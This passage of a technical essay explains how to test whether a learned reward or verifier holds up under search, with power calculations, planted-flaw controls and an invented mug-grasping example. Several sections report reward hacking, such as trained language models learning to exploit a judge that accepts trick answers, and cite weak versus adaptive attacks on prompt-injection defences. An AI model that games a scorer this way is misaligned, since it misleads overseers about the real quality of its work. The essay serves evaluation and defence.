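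An ensemble of scorers can still help. On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, subtracting the scorers' disagreement from their average score raised return under hard search from 504 to 801. With human labels, it raised return only from 216 to 261. The difference suggests that the penalty corrected for errors on which the scorers disagreed but not for errors they shared.

An outside measure also must not share the scorer's errors. When the person who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs of plans for Bakshi and Bose's safeguard, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time. The failures occurred partly because both people called about 70% of pairs ties, which left mostly the easier pairs. After a correction for ties, the planner also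 opened the drawer in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings.

*No Free Checker* proposes a related check for trained policies. It divides the improvement measured by a panel of verifiers not used in training by the improvement measured by the training verifier. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio is a warning sign of overoptimization, but a high ratio doesn't rule it out, because the panel may miss the same errors as the training verifier.

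Afrin and Shihab show that if one noisy outside measure stands in for true quality, its noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two measures with independent errors can correct for this, but they may be hard to find. Two held-out judges in their study had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or an open drawer, the result is a much better measure.

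### How many trials a flat curve needs

A study has 80% power to detect a fall if it would find a statistically significant difference in 80% of repetitions. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and independent trials, each arm (each value of N under comparison) needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power.

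| Fall in success | Trials needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 90 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 |

With 50 trials per arm, a study has only about an 8% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 45%. If both arms succeed half the time, the 95% interval for the difference is about 20 points either way, so a finding of "no significant change" is compatible with a serious loss.

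Repeated trials in the same situation provide less information than independent ones. If a study runs m trials from each starting state and their outcomes have a correlation of r, its effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 10 trials from each of 50 states and r = 0.5, the 500 trials are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. This is why *No Free Checker* recommends reporting the number of independent trials behind every success rate. Landesberg handled the same problem by resampling prompts together with all their candidates to calculate confidence intervals.

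### Pairing, margins and subgroups

Pairing can reduce the number of trials needed. In a paired design, each prompt or starting state goes through both arms, and only the cases where the outcomes differ affect the comparison. Suppose 10% of cases change from success to failure and 5% change from failure to success. The success rate again falls by 5 points, but the study needs only about 470 pairs, or 940 trials, compared with 3,120 trials for independent arms.

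Best-of-N allows even closer pairing, because the first 128 of 256 candidates can serve as the smaller pool. Afrin and Shihab nested their pools this way. Without ties, the same candidate wins both pools half the time, so the outcome cannot change for those prompts. In a robot task, the pools match only at the first decision, because different choices then lead to different situations.

Pairing helps more when the two arms disagree on fewer questions. Hou describes a one-percentage-point difference over 1,319 shared questions as meaningful in a paired comparison. At the usual 5% significance level, that is true only if the arms disagree on no more than about 3% of the questions.

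A run that finds no fall may still have missed one. To support a claim of robustness, engineers should decide before the run how large a loss is acceptable (the equivalence margin), then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Only a fall matters here, so a one-sided 95% bound is enough. If the true success rate is 50% in both arms and the margin is 5 percentage points, 80% power requires about 1,240 independent trials per arm. If the trials are paired and outcomes differ in 15% of pairs, it requires about 370 pairs. Afrin and Shihab apply this standard to their own small training experiment and conclude that its three pairs of runs could establish neither a benefit nor equivalence.

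Testing several values of N raises the chance of a false alarm, so a claim that true reward fell at some N needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate confidence bounds that hold for all tested values of N at once, even if engineers choose an N after seeing the data. A claim that every tested N stays within the margin needs no correction, because each N has to pass.

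The average can also hide a group of tasks on which true reward falls, as it did in the faulty-simulator study. Suppose success falls from 50% to 20% on a tenth of the prompts and rises by 3.3 points on the rest. The average does not change, so the pooled data would not reveal the problem at any sample size. Within the affected group, about 36 independent trials per arm give 80% power to detect the drop. Testing ten such groups, with a correction for all ten, requires about 61 trials per arm in each. Engineers should define the groups before seeing the results, because searching many possible groups will usually turn up one that fell by chance.

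## Experiments that separate a robust reward from a weak search

The records of a flat run often fit both a reliable reward and a search that never reached the reward's mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, engineers have to change something and search again. *No Free Checker* lists a deliberate search for wrongly scored behaviour as one of three ways to validate a robot verifier, alongside agreement with fixed labels and the quality of the policy it trains. Researchers who test image classifiers faced the same ambiguity years earlier, and several of their checks also apply here.

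### Weak attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. To test a defence, researchers run an attack, which searches for such an alteration within a size limit. If the attack fails, either the defence works or the attack is too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them relied on depriving the attack of a useful gradient, which shows how to alter the image. Better attacks under the original size limits broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

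The paper also lists warning signs of a weak attack. With no limit on the alteration, an attack should succeed every time, because it could replace the image with a different one. Success should also rise as the limit grows, and random guessing should not find examples that the attack missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such signs into a checklist. It recommends plotting accuracy against the size limit until the attack always succeeds, doubling the number of search steps to see whether the attack finds more examples, and testing any new attack on a deliberately broken model.

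Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. The checklist includes a warning that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat five of the warning signs as a conclusive test, although gradients can be useless even when none of those signs appear.

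Weak attacks can also make language model defences look robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of 12 defences withstood strong attacks adapted to them. The original evaluations had used weaker or fixed attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average on one model, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *Position* (2025) argues that robustness is harder to define and measure for language models than it was for image classifiers, partly because language models have no single well-defined task.

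Unlike an attack, which targets failures, a search against a learned reward targets high scores and may find better outputs as well as exploits. Removing the limit on the search is therefore mainly a check on the search itself. Loosening the limit can't lower the highest attainable learned reward. If the search finds no higher scores with much more freedom, it may be failing to use that freedom.

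| Change | Evidence for a robust reward | Evidence for a weak search or a flawed reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen one restriction | True reward holds or rises | Learned reward rises and true reward falls | A new run for each setting |
| Plant a known flaw | The search finds it, and true reward falls | The search misses it, and the curve stays flat | A modified scorer and repeat runs |
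| Search with the true reward | Results are close to those with the learned reward | Results are much better, and the gap grows with pressure | True reward for every candidate |
| Change the optimizer or base policy | True reward holds in each case | True reward falls in some cases | New code, tuning and training |
| Add labels where the search goes | Results under strong search barely change | Results under strong search improve | New labels and a retrained scorer |

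### Loosening one restriction at a time

The most direct test keeps N fixed and widens the search in one respect. Depending on the method, engineers can increase the radius of corrections, the step cap or the number of steps, or lower the penalty β or the temperature. They should continue until true reward falls or the optimization pressure clearly exceeds what they plan to use in deployment.

Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates two rare, poor ones. The base policy has an average true reward of 0.31. A restricted search, which can shift probabilities only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount, reaches 0.60 at its loosest setting. Best-of-N with the same scorer peaks at 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as N grows. A team that used only the restricted search would have seen no sign of the scorer's flaw. Restricting the search does not protect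 against a flaw close to the base policy. With a second scorer, which overrates the most common output, the restricted search ends at a true reward of 0.04.

A temperature sweep takes relatively little compute because it needs no training. In Bakshi and Bose's sweep with 300 human labels, the drawer already stayed shut in every run at a temperature of 0.1, well above the strongest optimization setting of 0.01.

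A sweep of β takes more compute, since each value needs its own training run. It can also show true reward improving as the penalty weakens. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made hacking rarer, but raising β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. An improvement between two strong penalties therefore doesn't show what happens under a weak one. The number of steps is also worth sweeping separately, because in *SpecBench* (2026) the gap between the proxy score and real performance widened as coding agents received more steps.

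Widening the search radius while keeping N fixed can give misleading results. If a search samples corrections uniformly from a six-dimensional ball, doubling the radius makes the ball 64 times as large, so the original region receives one sixty-fourth as many candidates. True reward may fall because good corrections have become scarce, even if the search has found no exploit. The search may also miss a small exploit in the new region. Repeating the search at the widest radius with a larger N helps with both problems, and running it with the true reward shows whether good candidates are still available.

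### Planting a flaw of known size

A positive control runs the same search against a reward with a known flaw. If the search can't find the flaw, its flat curve isn't evidence that a reward is free of other flaws that are equally hard to reach.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a control for image classifiers. They kept the defended classifier's internal features and trained a new final layer to separate slightly altered images from images altered by the maximum amount allowed. This guaranteed that an adversarial example existed within the attack's reach. In 11 of 13 published evaluations, the original attack did not reliably find it. One attack succeeded only 4% of the time, but always succeeded after the team fixed a bug and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75. The corrected attack also reduced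 the original defence's accuracy from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

For a learned reward, engineers can plant a flaw by adding a bonus for some feature of the output. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses

biased score = ordinary score + α · b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the flaw. For a test of overoptimization, outputs with the feature must also have a low true reward. Otherwise the search could find the flaw without causing a fall.

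The rarity of the feature matters as much as the size of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is large enough that any output with the feature ranks first. Over 1,000 prompts, best-of-256 would pick an output with the feature about 226 times if the feature appears in one in 1,000 outputs, but only about 2.6 times if it appears in one in 100,000. If those outputs were bad, average quality would fall noticeably in the first case but barely change in the second.

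In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) varied how rarely a model gave trick answers before reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. The ordinary model never learned to exploit this judge. In 76,800 attempts during training, it gave only 5 trick answers across all 14 kinds studied. The researchers then included trick answers in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and the resulting models learned to exploit the same judge in all three runs on hard problems. The ordinary model had failed to exploit the judge because it almost never gave the answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

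Lyu and colleagues estimate how often training rewards a trick by multiplying how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result exposure. A trick that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times in each training step of 256 answers. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step, or about 0.75% of answers, took hold in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps. Finding no exploitation in a test of that length is therefore weak evidence about rarer flaws.

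The control must also use the same prompts as the original test. In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and on easy ones even tricks with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a successful trick gains little when most of the others are correct. Each accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

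A planted flaw can be too easy or too hard to find. Against one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so even a poor attack could pass. They recommend starting with a hard version and easing it until the search succeeds almost every time, then comparing the search with random guessing. The control can also miss mistakes in how researchers use a search. One faulty evaluation passed because its attack worked, even though the researchers had aimed it at the wrong label.

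The outcome measure may also be too coarse to reveal overoptimization. The deliberately faulty simulators of Khattar and colleagues were effectively positive controls. Average safe completion did not fall as N grew, even though the search was finding the planted errors. The number of decisions where the robot took an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with the weakly responding arm, and from 16 to 42 with the strongly responding one.

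### Searching with the true reward

A ground-truth control replaces the learned reward with the true one and leaves everything else unchanged, including the base policy, optimizer and budget. If true reward still falls, the search itself is causing the decline. If true reward rises much further than it did with the learned reward, the search could reach better outputs, but the learned reward failed to select them.

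The useful quantity is the gap between the two searches at each level of pressure. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, harder search widened the gap on HalfCheetah but narrowed it on Hopper:

| Task | Search | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Gentle | 884 | 480 | 404 |
| HalfCheetah | Hard | 980 | 262 | 718 |
| Hopper | Gentle | 575 | 468 | 107 |
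| Hopper | Hard | 396 | 356 | 40 |

Errors in the learned reward explain the decline on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, harder search lowered return even more when it used the true reward, so the decline there is not evidence of overoptimization.

This control can also explain a flat line. In Khattar and colleagues' frying-pan task, the robot almost always failed with the faulty simulator, but safe completion reached 100% with an error-free one. Although each point covers only ten episodes, the difference is large enough to rule out a shortage of good actions as the cause of the failures.

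A perfect short-term score may still be a poor guide to the whole task, as on Hopper. The true reward can also contain an unwelcome trade-off. Khattar and colleagues note that even with an error-free simulator, the search may select an action correctly predicted to be unsafe, because progress on the task outweighs the safety penalty. Reweighting the two parts of the score, rather than improving the predictions, would address this.

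Like the oracle curve, this control requires the true reward of every candidate, or of every sample in training, so it may only be practical in a simulator or on a small set of tasks with checkable answers.

### Changing the optimizer or the base policy

A different search method may reach flaws that more samples would not. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied a planner whose model of a cart's motion left out a wall. The largest reward lay beyond the wall. When the planner drew a new random push at every time step, the pushes mostly cancelled out and no simulated path reached that reward, so the planner behaved the same with the faulty model as with the correct one. When the planner held each push for several steps, its simulated paths in the faulty model passed through where the wall should have been, and it drove the cart into the real wall in every episode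 and left it there. The error was in the motion model, but a search can miss a flaw in a learned reward in the same way.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against running many nearly identical attacks and against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. Similarly, engineers who trained a scorer on outputs from one search should test it with another that explores outputs differently, for example by building on earlier successes instead of drawing fresh samples.

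Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, whereas training can carry an exploit from one prompt to others. *Wrong the Same Way* compared a policy that shared parameters across prompts with one that used separate parameters for each prompt. With plain gradient descent, the shared policy's hack rate ranged from 5% to 100% across settings. The separate policy always hacked less than its base model. A test that optimizes each prompt separately can therefore miss an exploit that spreads only through shared parameters.

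Changing the base policy can matter just as much. Lyu and colleagues took three starting models that differed in how often they used each trick and trained them against the same judge. Different tricks took hold first in different models. Another judge was vulnerable with only one of the three starting models, so it might have seemed safe if only the other two had been tested.

A new optimizer can fail because of bugs or poor settings, so it needs its own positive control. A new base policy changes the quality of the candidates. A lower success rate after switching either one is evidence against the reward only if the rate falls as optimization pressure increases, or is well below that of a ground-truth control with the same policy.

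### Repairing the reward and testing again

When a stronger search finds failures, engineers can label outputs from that search, retrain the scorer and repeat the test. If the scorer failed because it lacked data on such outputs, these labels should help more than the same number of labels on other outputs.

Bakshi and Bose's drawer task fits this pattern, because return under hard search rose when half of the 500 synthetic labels came from the planner's own episodes. They collected those labels by training a scorer on 250 recorded pairs and letting the planner search against it. With the new scorer, the robot opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 with recorded pairs alone, though the difference could be chance. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised return from 834 to 975, and the robot succeeded in all ten runs.

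Engineers can also remove a specific flaw and see whether the failure disappears. Luo and colleagues suspected that Robometer was rewarding the robot for moving the wrong drawer. They rescored each attempt on edited images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its starting position. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 percentage points after training on these scores, compared with 10.9 after training on the original scores. Success rose by 14.1 points instead of 10.2.

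A repair to the scorer can redirect the search to another flaw. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had taken hold first. Another trick took over each time, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 training steps. The repeat test therefore has to be a new search against the repaired scorer, because rescoring the old failures would show only whether the repair covers those examples.

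### Any reward breaks under enough search

An evaluation should report the range of optimization pressure over which true reward holds, rather than simply call a reward robust or not robust. If some search will break nearly any learned reward, finding one says little about a particular reward, but the pressure at which true reward starts to fall is still informative. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold. If true reward doesn't fall during testing, the evaluation should report the highest pressure tested. In either case, it should compare the reported pressure with the pressure in deployment.

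A company that plans to use best-of-16, for example, will apply at most 1.8 nats of optimization pressure per answer. If true reward holds up to best-of-256, or 4.5 nats without ties, the test has a reasonable margin. If the company later trains the policy against the scorer and keeps best-of-16, it should measure distance from the original base policy, because the pressure from training adds to the pressure from best-of-16.

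Rare, serious failures need their own limit and a test large enough to check it. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million barely affects average quality, but a service that gives ten million best-of-16 answers a day could produce 160 failures daily. A test with 1,000 prompts and 256 candidates each would contain only about 0.26 exploits on average.

### An invented evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A simulated robot arm lifts mugs. Its base policy proposes a grasp point, and a residual search samples N offsets uniformly from a disc of radius 2 mm. A learned verifier scores the resulting grasps, and the robot uses the one with the highest score. It makes this choice once per attempt.

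The engineers decide beforehand that a fall of more than 2 percentage points is unacceptable. They use the same 2,000 starting positions for every N and include each smaller pool in the larger ones. On 500 of the positions, they also run every candidate to find the best possible choice.

| N | Learned reward | Success, verifier's choice | Success, random choice | Success, best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
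| 4 | 0.60 | 71.0% | 70% | 73% |
| 16 | 0.62 | 71.2% | 70% | 75% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 70.9% | 70% | 76% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 71.1% | 70% | 76% |

The curve is flat, but the choice of candidate can do little to raise or lower the success rate. Even a selector that always picked the worst of 256 candidates would succeed in 64% of attempts, so the engineers widen the disc and repeat the test.

| Radius | Random choice | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | Best possible, N = 256 | Learned reward, N = 256 |
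|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 70% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 76% | 0.63 |
| 4 mm | 69% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| 8 mm | 64% | 70% | 74% | 77% | 77% | 94% | 0.74 |
| 16 mm | 49% | 58% | 65% | 62% | 37% | 98% | 0.91 |

The verifier's choices take 32,000 simulated attempts, and the best-possible column takes 512,000. At 16 mm, random offsets do much worse on average, but a perfect selector would succeed 98% of the time, so the wider search is not the cause of the fall. With 256 candidates, the verifier's choices get their highest average score but succeed less often than random ones. Recordings show the gripper closing just beside the handle, where the verifier scores the grasp as secure. About three in 1,000 candidates land there at 16 mm, and none do at 8 mm.

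At 8 mm, success is 77% with both 64 and 256 candidates. The two settings give different outcomes in 8% of starting positions, so the one-sided 95% bound on the fall in success is about 1 point, which is within the limit. To find out what this test could have missed, the engineers plant a flaw. They give the top score to every grasp in a small patch of the disc and count any attempt from that patch as a failure. The table gives the expected success rates.

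| Share of candidates in the patch | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67.2% | 63.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70.0% | 73.9% | 76.5% | 75.1% |

The search exposes a flaw that appears in one in 1,000 candidates, but a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 would stay within the limit because it lowers success by only about 1.5 points between 64 and 256 candidates.

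The engineers can now claim that, with this base policy and mugs like those in the test, choosing among up to 256 offsets within 8 mm doesn't lower success by more than 2 points. The test would have exposed a flaw that gives top scores to harmful candidates if it affected one candidate in 1,000, but not one in 10,000. When offsets can reach 16 mm, the verifier is unsafe with 64 or more candidates.

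The company plans to use 16 offsets within 4 mm, which is well inside the tested range. This result doesn't justify training the policy against the verifier, because training could make grasps beside the handle common. To justify that, the engineers would need to label such grasps, retrain the verifier and test it again while training a policy against it.
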